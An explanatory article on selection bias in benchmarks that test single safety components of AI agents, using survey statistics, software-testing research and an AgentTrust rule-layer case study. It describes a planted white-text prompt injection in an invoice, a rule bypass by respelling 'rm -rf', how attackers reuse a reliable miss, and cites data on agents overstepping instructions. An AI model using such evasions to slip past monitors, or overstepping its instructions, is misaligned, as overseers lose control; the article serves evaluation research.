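# Selection bias in safety benchmarks built to test specific system components

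## What is a benchmark that targets one component, and what can bias it?

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes safety benchmarks as curated datasets combined with scoring metrics. Developers run an AI system on these fixed test cases to estimate how often it behaves unsafely. Many AI products surround a language model with several safeguards, and some benchmarks exercise only one of them. A component-targeted benchmark consists of cases that somebody wrote or chose with one known safeguard in mind. That choice can push the score above or below what the safeguard would achieve on the inputs that matter in practice. Statisticians call this gap selection bias. A telephone poll has the same problem if the people who answer vote differently from the people who don't.

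### One request through a protected agent

A hypothetical office assistant runs on a large language model (LLM) and can read a company's files, run commands and send email. A program that takes actions like these, rather than only producing text, is called an agent. An employee asks the assistant to add up the invoices in a folder and email the total to the accounts department.

An input filter first checks the request and the invoices. In this assistant, the filter is a guard model, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The main model then reads the material and decides what to do. Its developers have trained it to decline some requests, and these refusals are also a safeguard, though one inside the model. If the main model proposes an email, a rule layer compares the proposed action with fixed text patterns and blocks any match, such as a command containing "rm -rf",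 which deletes a folder and everything in it. Whatever passes the rules goes to an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to assess whether the action is safe. Finally, an output filter scans the assistant's reply for things like bank details.

Each of these five parts is a component, meaning a part of the system with its own safety job. The system is all of them together, tools included. Real agents arrange their components differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's programming agent, Claude Code, as having a probe that scans what the agent reads, a set of rules that let plainly harmless actions through, and a model-based classifier that checks the rest. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places a rule engine in front of an LLM judge. The engine scores each action for risk, approves those with low scores, blocks those with high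 scores, and sends only those in between to the judge.

Suppose one invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to forward the whole folder to an outside address. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. A tester can turn it into an item, which is a single test case with its expected outcome (here, that the agent does not forward the folder).

Suppose the benchmark has 200 dangerous items of this sort. The rule layer on its own would let 60 through, and the complete system lets 10 through. The miss rate, the share of dangerous items that get through, is then 30% for the rule layer and 5% for the system. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a component or system blocks, so blocking 20 of 1,000 harmless requests gives a rate of 2%. Anthropic reports both rates for its classifier, calling them the false-negative rate and the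 false-positive rate.

Attack success rate depends on whether one counts attempts or attacked tasks. If a tester tries three wordings of an instruction in each of 50 folders, one at a time, and 9 of the 150 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 6%. If those 9 successes fall in 6 different folders, the rate per attacked task is 12%. A miss by one component is also different from a successful attack, since the input filter may overlook the white text and the main model may still ignore it.

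### Why developers test one part at a time

Engineers routinely test parts separately. Testers who look only at what the whole system lets through can miss a weak input filter, because a strong judge may block what the filter doesn't. To repair the filter, a developer needs test items that show where it fails.

Developers also need to know whether a change has undone earlier work. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a frozen regression suite, a compact set of important cases, including past failures, that developers rerun whenever the model version, prompt templates or underlying documents change. Zhou also recommends running prompts that probe prohibited topics directly against content classifiers and rule-based filters, and scoping each test to the layer most responsible for the risk. The results can also serve as evidence in regulated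 fields such as clinical research, where a company may have to show an auditor that a given safeguard works as claimed.

Several older test suites clearly state what their results can show. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of targeted tests for hate-speech detectors, describes its results as having negative predictive power, meaning that a failure reveals a weakness but a pass shows only that the detector lacks that particular weakness. It presents the tests as a complement to test sets of real hate speech. *XSTest* (2023), which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, includes the same caution.

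### How items come to depend on a component

The most obvious way to bias such a benchmark is to write its items from the component's own specification. A developer opens the rule layer's list, finds the pattern "rm -rf", and writes the item "Run rm -rf on the archive folder." The rule layer will block it, but the list gives the developer no reason to test other commands that delete a folder, which the rule layer might miss. Threat categories can cause a similar problem, since a tester who writes items for each heading in a taxonomy will write none for a danger the taxonomy lacks. This practice is widespread. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only known risks that the designers had defined in advance.

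Tuning can also make items dependent after they are written. Suppose the assistant's developers reword the judge's prompt until the judge gives the right verdict on the item "Share the client list with the new contractor". If they then report the judge's score on a set that includes this item, the score partly reflects that rewording. Anthropic tuned the fast first stage of its Claude Code classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the published 6.6% miss rate for that stage comes from the same set. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a safety layer for agents' tool use, marks one of its headline scores as the result of a patched ruleset.

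Other items enter a benchmark because the component failed on them. For example, the office assistant sends a contract to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, someone notices, and the incident becomes an item. Zhou recommends also adding attacks discovered by red teams, groups whose task is to break the system. Such an item counts against the component until the developers repair it, and afterwards the same item is very likely to count in its favour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a cycle of this kind, in which the safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic attacks that had succeeded and Anthropic hardened the classifier against them.

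Filtering for failure, which means keeping only the items a component gets wrong, is more drastic. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 invoices with planted instructions, runs them through the input filter, and keeps only the 40 that it lets pass. One of those might contain an instruction in Welsh, formatted as a payment notice at the foot of the page. The filter stopped 96% of the original invoices, but it scores zero on a benchmark made from the 40 it missed. Designers filter this way deliberately, because items that every model passes cannot distinguish between models. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a pipeline for testing models that handle images and text. The pipeline selects items for their ability to elicit obviously harmful responses, their variety, and how well they separate models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI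 built around cases its existing models were not yet handling well.

Finally, a tester may assign each attack to the layer it should probe. For the office assistant, that could mean a request whose honest answer contains a bank account number, meant to trigger the output filter. Lin and colleagues use five attack types. They assign poisoned task descriptions and tool outputs to the layer that filters input, doctored tool descriptions to the layer that controls what tools may do, and forged conversation history to the protected memory. The fifth type combines the other four. Assigning attacks this way ensures that every layer is tested, but mostly against the attacks its designers expected. The benchmark also leaves out any attack that belongs to no layer, unless somebody thinks of it separately.

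### The population behind a score

A benchmark score describes the items that produced it, but people nearly always want it to describe the target population, the larger set of inputs about which someone is making a safety claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes, for benchmarks in general, between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. For attack success rates, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asks evaluators to state what counts as success, what distribution of harmful requests they have in mind, and what conditions the attacker works under. The measured rate estimates a definite quantity only once these are specified.

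Selection bias is the part of the gap between a component's score on the chosen items and its score on the target population that is caused by how the items were chosen. Suppose the rule layer misses 2% of the deletion commands that its developers wrote from its own list, but would miss 40% of the deletion commands that attackers might send. The measured miss rate is then 38 percentage points too low. If the developers had kept only commands that the rule layer missed, the measured rate would be 100%, which is 60 points too high. Selection biases the score when an item's chance of being included in the benchmark is correlated with the component's chance of failing on it.

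The same items can therefore be biased for one claim and sound for another. If the claim is that the rule layer blocks every pattern on its list, then items written from the list are the right ones, and a 2% miss rate means that two rules in a hundred don't work. The error is to treat a targeted test's score as a measure of the whole system. Yu and colleagues find that people in the field ordinarily speak of resistance to specific prompts as if it were safety in general. One of the five benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed worried that safety benchmarks could give model developers "a false sense" of safety.

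It is easy to confuse a benchmark's items with ordinary use or with the dangerous requests people actually send. Ordinary use is mostly harmless, and some topics appear far more often than others. In figures that Yu and colleagues take from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content makes up about 5.9% of queries and self-harm about 0.05%, so a benchmark with equal numbers of items on each would be very different from real traffic. People also may not phrase dangerous requests the way testers do. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a set of 100 clear-cut and extremely unsafe prompts, comes with a warning that actual users may not commonly send prompts like these.

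The remaining population consists of the inputs a determined attacker would send. It has no fixed composition, because an attacker who sees "rm -rf" blocked will try something else. An input's frequency in ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to its frequency in this population, because an input that no employee would send by accident may be the one that works, and the attacker can send it as often as the system allows.

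Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show how much results can differ between test sets. The full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, a measure of false alarms in ordinary use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company. In the later work with Apollo, the miss rate across the attacks was 12% before hardening and 7% after. Anthropic says those attacks were "built to find where the classifier fails" and warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. In its system card, OpenAI likewise evaluates challenging and representative prompts separately, and notes that error rates on the challenging set do not represent average production traffic.

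### Errors of other kinds

A score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to how the items were chosen. The most familiar is a small sample. For a miss rate of 17% on 52 items, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%. More items of the same kind would narrow that range but wouldn't reduce selection bias, because even 50,000 items would all still come from the rule layer's list. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic mismeasurement from sampling variation, which is the only one of the two that confidence intervals address.

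Wrong labels are a different problem. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical model outputs to eight automated evaluators taken from published red-teaming papers. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to one evaluator, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to a human annotator. Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm, and some was error. The evaluator with the highest rate had counted 32 refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons.

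Leakage occurs when test items end up in a model's training data, which can happen to any benchmark published on the public internet. The model may then do well on those items because it has seen them before. A leaked benchmark would give an inflated score even if its items perfectly represented ordinary use. Leakage resembles tuning, because in both cases the items have shaped the component they later test. But tuning involves a decision by developers to score a component on items they had already used to adjust it, whereas leakage can happen without anyone intending or noticing it.

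## How does the choice of test items change the score?

Survey statisticians use an exact formula for selection bias in polls. The formula also applies to benchmarks, with test items in place of respondents and misses in place of votes.

### The formula

For a dangerous input x in the target population, m(x) is 1 if the component misses x and 0 if it catches it, and s(x) is the weight with which x enters the benchmark. This weight is proportional to how likely testers are to include x, so an input they would never include has weight zero. E[...] is an average over the target population, so E[m] is the true miss rate and E[s] is the average weight. E[sm] is the average of s(x) times m(x), to which only missed inputs contribute.

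Apart from chance variation, the benchmark's miss rate is the weight of the missed inputs divided by the weight of all inputs, or E[sm]/E[s]. The covariance of s and m, written Cov(s, m), equals E[sm] − E[s]E[m]. It is positive if missed inputs tend to carry more weight than caught ones, negative if they tend to carry less, and zero if the average weights are the same. Solving for E[sm] and dividing by E[s] gives:

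E[sm] / E[s] = E[m] + Cov(s, m) / E[s]

The last term is the selection bias. Since E[s] is positive, the bias has the same sign as the covariance. If the covariance is negative, the measured miss rate is too low and the component looks safer than it is. A positive covariance has the opposite effect.

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives the formula for the case where s is 1 for everyone in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Meng points out that the formula is pure algebra and needs no assumption about how the data arose. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives an approximate version in which s is each person's probability of taking part.

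The formula assumes that m(x) is correct. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that Meng's framework doesn't account for measurement error and only covers estimating a population average. Both limits matter for benchmarks. An evaluator that counts refusals as successful attacks adds an error that the covariance term doesn't include. A developer who only wants to know whether the new rule layer catches more deletion commands than the old one can find out from items that would give a badly wrong overall miss rate.

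### Two benchmarks for one rule layer

Suppose that 40% of the dangerous actions the office assistant might take carry a fixed text signature, such as "rm -rf", and that the rule layer misses 5% of these. The other 60% are dangerous because of their intent, and the rule layer misses 80% of them. For instance, an email that sends the client list to a competitor may contain the same words as one that sends it to a colleague. The rule layer's true miss rate across all dangerous actions is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 80% = 50%.

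Suppose the developers now write a benchmark mostly from the layer's own pattern list, so that 90% of the items carry a signature and 10% depend on intent. The miss rate on this benchmark is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. In the formula, each signature action has weight 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and each intent action has weight 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The average weight is 1 and E[sm] is 0.125, so the covariance is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375, which means the score is 37.5 percentage points too low. Raising the share of signature items by ten points would lower the score by another 7.5 points, with no change to the rule layer.

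Another tester starts from a fair sample of 1,000 dangerous actions and runs them all through the rule layer, which misses 500. To make the benchmark hard, the tester keeps all 500 misses but only 50 of the 500 catches. The miss rate on these 550 items is 91%. A missed action has weight 1 and a caught one has weight 0.1, so E[s] is 0.55 and the covariance is 0.5 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.225. Dividing 0.225 by 0.55 gives an upward bias of 41 percentage points.

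The mix of test items can also reverse a ranking if a benchmark combines misses and false alarms into one error rate. Suppose a cautious filter misses 10% of dangerous items and blocks 20% of harmless ones, while a permissive filter misses 30% and blocks 2%. If four fifths of the items are harmless, the permissive filter has the lower error rate, at 7.6% against 18%. If four fifths are dangerous, the cautious filter has the lower rate, at 12% against 24.4%. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point in general terms and treats the mix as a design decision, which also determines how much a missed block counts relative to a needless one.

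### More items narrow the error bar around the wrong number

The table shows what happens when developers add more items to the benchmark written from the pattern list, assuming all items are independent draws from the same 90/10 mix.

| Items | Measured miss rate | 95% margin of error | Bias | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5% | ±4.6 points | −37.5 points | 16 |
| 2,000 | 12.5% | ±1.4 points | −37.5 points | 51 |
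| 20,000 | 12.5% | ±0.5 points | −37.5 points | 160 |

The last column grows with the square root of the number of items. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same growth for election polls when the share of the population polled and the correlation between answering and voting intention are held fixed.

Even a very weak correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer can make a large sample much less accurate. In a survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and voting for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

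Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with AI data. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model on a scale of 1 to 100, so they could compute the true averages. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. When a sample covered 5% of the responses, the correlation between being sampled and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. As the samples grew, the bias persisted, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

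Meng's version of the formula shows how such a small correlation can matter. The error equals the correlation times √((1 − f)/f) times the standard deviation of the outcome, where f is the fraction of the population sampled. At f = 5%, the middle factor is 4.4, so a correlation of 0.029 shifts the average by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Benchmarks usually cover a far smaller fraction of their target population, which makes the middle factor much larger.

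### When reweighting repairs the score

Sometimes testers can correct the score without writing new items. For the benchmark written from the pattern list, they can compute separate miss rates for signature items (5%) and intent items (80%). Weighting these rates by each type's share of the population (40% and 60%) gives an average of 50%, which is the true rate.

According to Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, this kind of correction requires that every kind of input had some chance of selection and that, among inputs with the same known features, selection did not depend on the outcome. Here, the second condition means that the benchmark's intent items must be no harder or easier for the rule layer than intent actions in general. The testers also need the population shares from a source outside the benchmark.

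The corrected score is less precise. Only about 20 of the 200 items in this benchmark depend on intent, but after reweighting they make up 60% of the score, so the margin of error grows from 4.6 points to about 10.6. Bethlehem describes a similar tradeoff in web surveys that researchers correct against a small reference survey. The correction reduces bias, but the result is only about as precise as the small survey alone.

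Reweighting by type of action doesn't correct the benchmark that kept every miss, because the tester favoured misses within each type. Its miss rates are 34.5% on signature items and 97.6% on intent items, and weighting these by the population shares gives 72%, still 22 points too high. The tester can correct the score if they wrote down the selection rule. Each caught action had a one in ten chance of being kept, so each remaining catch should count ten times. That gives 500 misses and 500 catches, a miss rate of 50%. Kawano and colleagues use the same principle, weighting each graded item by the inverse of its probability of selection. They also warn that nobody can check a selection process, or a correction for it, from the graded items alone, so a tester who lost the rule could not recover it from the 550 items.

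Weighting can't correct for a kind of input that is missing from the benchmark altogether. Suppose the developers write only signature items and measure a miss rate of 5%. Intent actions make up 60% of the population but none of the benchmark, so weighting them would mean dividing by zero. The rule layer's true miss rate would be 2% if it caught every intent action and 62% if it missed them all, and the benchmark result would be the same in both cases. For a survey that leaves out people without internet access, Bethlehem gives the bias as the missing group's share times the difference between the two groups. For the rule layer that is 0.6 × (5% − 80%), or −45 points, but the developers can't calculate it without knowing the 80% miss rate on intent actions, which they would need intent items to measure.

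Polling shows that reweighting can leave much of the selection bias in place. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 2006, three polling firms questioned between 1,000 and 2,500 members of web panels and reweighted the answers. According to Bethlehem's comparison, their predictions were off by an average of 1.27 to 2.00 seats per party. A survey of 2,600 people chosen at random from the population register was off by 0.36 seats. That survey also used face-to-face interviews, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

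Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to reweight safety benchmark results, which is to multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8%) and prompts involving hate or toxicity (95.1%). After the results are weighted by how often such prompts appear in WildChat, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. The calculation doesn't account for how bad each failure would be. It also assumes that the benchmark's prompts in each category are about as hard to refuse as those people actually send.

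### Average miss rates and the worst input

Traffic logs can supply the population shares for ordinary use, but an attacker's inputs have no fixed shares. Once an attacker finds one reliable miss, they can use it every time, which puts all the formula's weight on misses. The miss rate that matters is then 100%, whether the average over all dangerous inputs was 50% or 0.01%.

Suppose the rule layer blocks "rm -rf" but not "rm -r -f", which does the same thing. In a benchmark of 10,000 varied commands, the second spelling might appear once, adding 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate. But what matters to an attacker is the maximum of m(x) over the inputs they can find, which is 1 here. Reweighting the benchmark's items would change the average but would not turn it into a maximum.

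When a component behaves randomly, m(x) becomes a probability. An LLM judge, for example, may give different verdicts on the same text. If an input has a 5% chance of getting past the judge and an attacker can send it 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, assuming the verdicts are independent. That figure depends on how many attempts the system allows, which an average over items doesn't reflect.

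A low average miss rate still gives some protection against attackers. Someone who drew dangerous inputs at random would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get past a layer that misses 0.01% of them. But attackers don't have to guess at random, and adversarial testing is needed to measure how quickly a competent one finds a miss.

Averages can hide bad cases even with no attacker present. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* cites an experiment in which adding irrelevant context made models do better on some items and worse on others. The average changed little because the gains and losses largely cancelled out, but performance on the worst-affected items fell substantially. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing a score weighted by actual use where possible, and a separate benchmark for rare but serious failures. The separate benchmark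 is a good idea, though its designers can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

### When targeted tests find more faults

Developers test to find faults they can fix as well as to estimate a miss rate, and a biased choice of items can help them find faults. Software engineers have studied when it helps. In partition testing, a tester uses the program's specification or code to divide the possible inputs into groups, then tests some from each group. In random testing, the tester draws from all the inputs without regard to groups. A component-targeted benchmark resembles a partition test that puts most of its items into a few groups.

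One textbook from the late 1970s called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while another recommended it for a program's final tests. In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared it with dividing the inputs into groups and testing each group, and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. In one of their simulations, the inputs fell into 25 groups. For each group, there was a 2% chance that the program failed on nearly every input, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 5% of them. With only 32 tests, random testing did as well as one test in each of the 25 groups.

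Many engineers found this hard to believe, and Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, reran the simulation with different failure rates and numbers of groups. Random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. Partition testing gained more when the failures lay in groups that random tests seldom reached. They concluded that partition testing's advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures are likely. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, found mathematically that partition testing can do many times worse than random testing if the groups that get most of the tests contain few failures.

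Suppose a program fails on 1% of its inputs. If a tester draws ten inputs at random, the probability of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Now suppose the tester suspects that failures are more common in a particular tenth of the inputs, so runs five tests there and spreads the other five over the rest.

If all the failures lie in the suspected tenth, the failure rate there is 10%, and the five targeted tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If none do, those five tests find nothing, and the other five find a failure with probability 5.4%, because the failure rate in the remaining nine tenths is 1.11%. Targeting beats random testing if the suspected tenth contains more than a tenth of the failures, and does worse if it contains less.

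A cautious tester can avoid the risk by dividing the tests in proportion to size, with one in the suspected tenth and nine in the rest. The probability of finding a failure is then 10% if all the failures are in the suspected tenth and just under 9.6% if none are, which is still slightly better than random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, present a proof that proportional division is the only division that is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. However, it gives up most of the possible gain. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures lie. Developers who know a component's weak points have good reason to concentrate their tests there.

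The tests that find the most failures give a poor estimate of the failure rate. In the example, the true rate is 1%, but the ten targeted tests will on average show a rate of 5% if all the failures lie in the suspected tenth, and 0.56% if none do. These errors follow from the covariance formula, since the tester has given extra weight to inputs that fail either more or less often than the rest.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for faults to remove. Operational testing draws inputs as they will occur in use, so it allows an estimate of reliability, which debug testing cannot defensibly provide. Finding more failures through debug testing also doesn't guarantee a more reliable program after repairs, because those failures may be ones that would hardly ever occur in use. However,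 Hamlet and Taylor argue that targeted tests are the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that ordinary use would reveal them too late. That is a strong reason to keep writing targeted items for a safety component, provided nobody reads their pass rate as the component's reliability.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. A study might compare people with advanced disease, whose results are easy to recognise, with healthy volunteers. In a clinic, doctors also see early cases and patients with other illnesses that produce similar results. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of people can misrepresent how a test performs in practice, which researchers came to call spectrum bias. A benchmark of blatant attacks and plainly harmless requests can have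 the same bias.

The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI for detecting ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms of rupture. (A factor of 14 is possible because such analyses usually compare odds rather than percentages.) But an unrepresentative sample doesn't always distort the result. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test, four of which used comparison patients whom nobody suspected of having the disease. Leaving out those four studies made no material difference to the test's overall accuracy.

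## When does such a benchmark make a system look safer than it is?

A benchmark built to test one component makes a system look safer than it is when the component catches the benchmark's items more reliably than other dangerous inputs. This is a particular risk when the same people write the component and the benchmark. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) and two earlier papers by the same developer provide an unusually detailed example. They report results for the rule layer of *AgentTrust* on four sets of items, from the set used to write the rules to one made by a different research team.

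A lower score on new items doesn't prove that the old score was too high. The new items might contain a different kind of threat, be harder for any safeguard, or have wrong labels. If the component is a model, it might also have seen the old items in training. Readers can use the published data to rule out some of these explanations, but rarely all of them.

### One rule layer on four test sets

AgentTrust checks each action that an agent proposes and returns one of four verdicts: "allow", "warn" (the action runs with a caution), "block", or "review" (the action goes to a human). Its rule layer has about 170 rules and a step that undoes common disguises, such as quotation marks in the middle of a command. AgentTrust can also consult an LLM judge, but the results below are for the rules alone. Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label exactly. The miss rate is the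 share of items labelled "block" that the rule layer allows or only warns about.

The first set has 300 items, fifty in each of six categories such as file operations and credential exposure. Its author drew on incident reports, catalogues of attack techniques and similar sources, and tried to pair dangerous actions with similar harmless ones. For example, deleting a folder of downloaded code is harmless, but an almost identical command deletes the whole disk. The author used these items to guide the development of the rules. *AgentTrust* reports the accuracy of earlier releases on the current 300 items. Accuracy rises from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68 and 97.7% with 86. The next release added 84 more rules and scored 97.0%. By then the rules made so few errors on this set that it was of little use for judging new ones.

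That 97.0% depends partly on four rules that match made-up domain names in the benchmark, such as evil.com and attacker.com. The rules decide six of the 300 items, but they would do nothing against an attacker with an ordinary-looking domain. AgentTrust doesn't load them in production, and the paper treats 95.0%, the accuracy without them, as its main result. The paper warns that when the same authors develop a system and its test, "the benchmark implicitly encodes the system's strengths", a wider problem it calls self-refereeing.

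To reduce this risk, the project team froze the rules, then wrote 630 more items. These cover programming tools, cloud services and package managers that the first set mostly leaves out, and about 95 contain disguised commands. Whenever an item exposed a missing rule, the team added the rule and kept the item. *AgentTrust* reports 96.7% accuracy on this set, but says this isn't a result on unseen items. It reports 95.4% in its comparison with other safeguards. A second *AgentTrust* paper, from June 2026, attributes the eight-item difference to the domain-name rules and to whether the tester clears the record of earlier actions between items.

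The June paper also introduced 189 items that were not used for tuning, covering cloud permissions and secrets, build systems, databases, network traffic, software packages and a few other areas. The project built them with an LLM and labelled them using a written rubric, and an independent annotator then relabelled them without seeing the original labels. Accuracy on this set was 48.1%. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 dangerous items, and its false alarm rate rose to 22.4%, from about 2% on the first two sets.

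All three sets came from the AgentTrust project. For an outside test, Yang used shell commands from RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky code. The rule layer missed 431 of the 558 snippets on which Yang could compare it with three LLM judges. This count treats "review" verdicts as misses, but that hardly affects the comparison with the other sets, because the rule layer returned "review" for only 3 of their 560 dangerous items.

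| Test set | Relation to the rules | Accuracy | Dangerous items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items | Guided their development | 95.0% | 8 of 129 (6.2%) |
| 630 items | Written after a freeze, then used for patches | 96.7% or 95.4% | 21 of 344 (6.1%) |
| 189 items | Not used for tuning | 48.1% | 46 of 87 (52.9%) |
| RedCode-Exec | Written by another team | No harmless items | 431 of 558 (77.2%) |

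The miss rates for the first two sets come from the later papers. The original paper gives 5.4% and 6.4%, each of which differs from the later figure by one item.

### Why the rule layer did worse on new items

Chance can't explain the difference between the second and third sets. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 4% to 9% on the 630-item set and about 42% to 63% on the 189-item set.

The patches seem to have made very little difference, even though the team scored the rule layer on items it had used to repair the layer. When Yang went back to the frozen rules, the result changed for only one of the 630 items, a dangerous one. Without the patches, the miss rate would have been about 6.4% instead of 6.1%.

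The items may have suited the rules from the start. Freezing the rules stops developers from adjusting them to new items, but the people who write those items still know what the rules detect and are likely to think of the same dangers. This would explain why the rule layer did equally well on a set that guided its development and on one the team wrote afterwards.

Wrong labels probably did not cause the fall on the third set. The set originally had 224 items, and the annotator agreed with the original label on 193. The disagreements were all between neighbouring labels, such as "warn" and "block", never between "allow" and "block". Yang discarded the 31 disputed items, which left mostly clear-cut cases and should, if anything, have made the set easier. Some labels could still be wrong if the LLM and the annotator both saw danger in harmless actions.

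The dangerous items weren't harder to recognise in general, either. According to the second *AgentTrust* paper, three strong LLM judges from two companies were 83.6% to 85.2% accurate on the third set and missed only 1.1% to 4.6% of its dangerous items. Each had missed a larger share of the dangerous items in the 630-item set.

The results for a cruder safeguard also give no sign that the third set was harder. This safeguard, a list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous commands included in the original paper, missed 88% of the dangerous items in the first set and 85% in the second. Yang later gives a miss rate for all three sets together, which implies that the list missed about 84% in the third. This is weak evidence, because a safeguard that misses so many items has little room to get worse. Still, the tuned rules lost most of their advantage over the list on the items that nobody had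 used for tuning.

The third set also contains a different kind of threat. According to the second *AgentTrust* paper, many of the dangerous actions in that set depend on intent rather than a fixed signature, as do the emails in the office assistant example.

Yang tested whether the rules were simply incomplete by writing extra ones for cloud services and build systems, using separate development items. Accuracy on the 189 items rose only to 56.1%. It rose from 40% to 70% for cloud permissions and secrets, but stayed at 29% for databases, 50% for software packages and 59% for monitoring tools.

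Yang concludes that the limit is structural. That must be right for two identical commands with different purposes. It is less certain that most of the rule layer's failures on this set are structural, because the evidence is one person's attempt to write more rules, tested on about two dozen items per category. The extra rules also caught 17 of the 46 items that the rule layer had missed, so it had missed those 17 only because nobody had yet written the rules. At the 6% miss rate of the earlier sets, the rule layer would have missed about 5 items, so the 17 account for roughly two fifths of the excess misses.

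Yang's papers also disagree about whether the default rules cover these actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* says they don't. The second *AgentTrust* paper says the rules already included cloud permissions, databases and credential files, and uses this to argue that adding more wouldn't help. If the second account is right, the existing cloud rules didn't fit well with how these actions look outside the project's own benchmarks.

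A miss rate of about 6% is therefore a fair estimate for the kinds of commands in the first two sets, but too low an estimate for all the dangerous actions an agent might take. If half of an agent's dangerous actions resembled the second set and half the third, the rule layer would miss about 30% of them.

The result on RedCode-Exec needs a separate explanation. The design of the rules can't be the main reason for it, because the LLM judges largely failed there too. Yang found that the judges missed between 336 and 407 of the 558 snippets (60% to 73%), while the same versions missed only 6% to 13% of the dangerous items in the other three sets, counted the same way. The rule layer was 4 to 17 percentage points worse than the judges on RedCode-Exec, compared with more than 40 points worse on the 189 items for the same three versions.

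The snippets may be hard for any safeguard that sees a command without knowing what the agent is working on. The labels may also raise the miss rate, because Yang scored every snippet as something to block. A warning about a mildly risky command therefore counts as a miss, the same as not detecting the risk at all. For both reasons, 77% shouldn't be taken as the rule layer's true miss rate, any more than 6% should. Nobody revised the items in any of the four sets to get past the rules, so the sets also don't measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

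### Guard models on public and new prompts

A guard model can become fitted to a test through its training, whereas developers fit rules to a test by hand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models from companies and institutes including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections. The other 145 were new, and many placed a questionable request in a business or research setting.

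The model with the best overall result, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard-7B, in second place, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points, so chance could explain IBM's drop but not the others.

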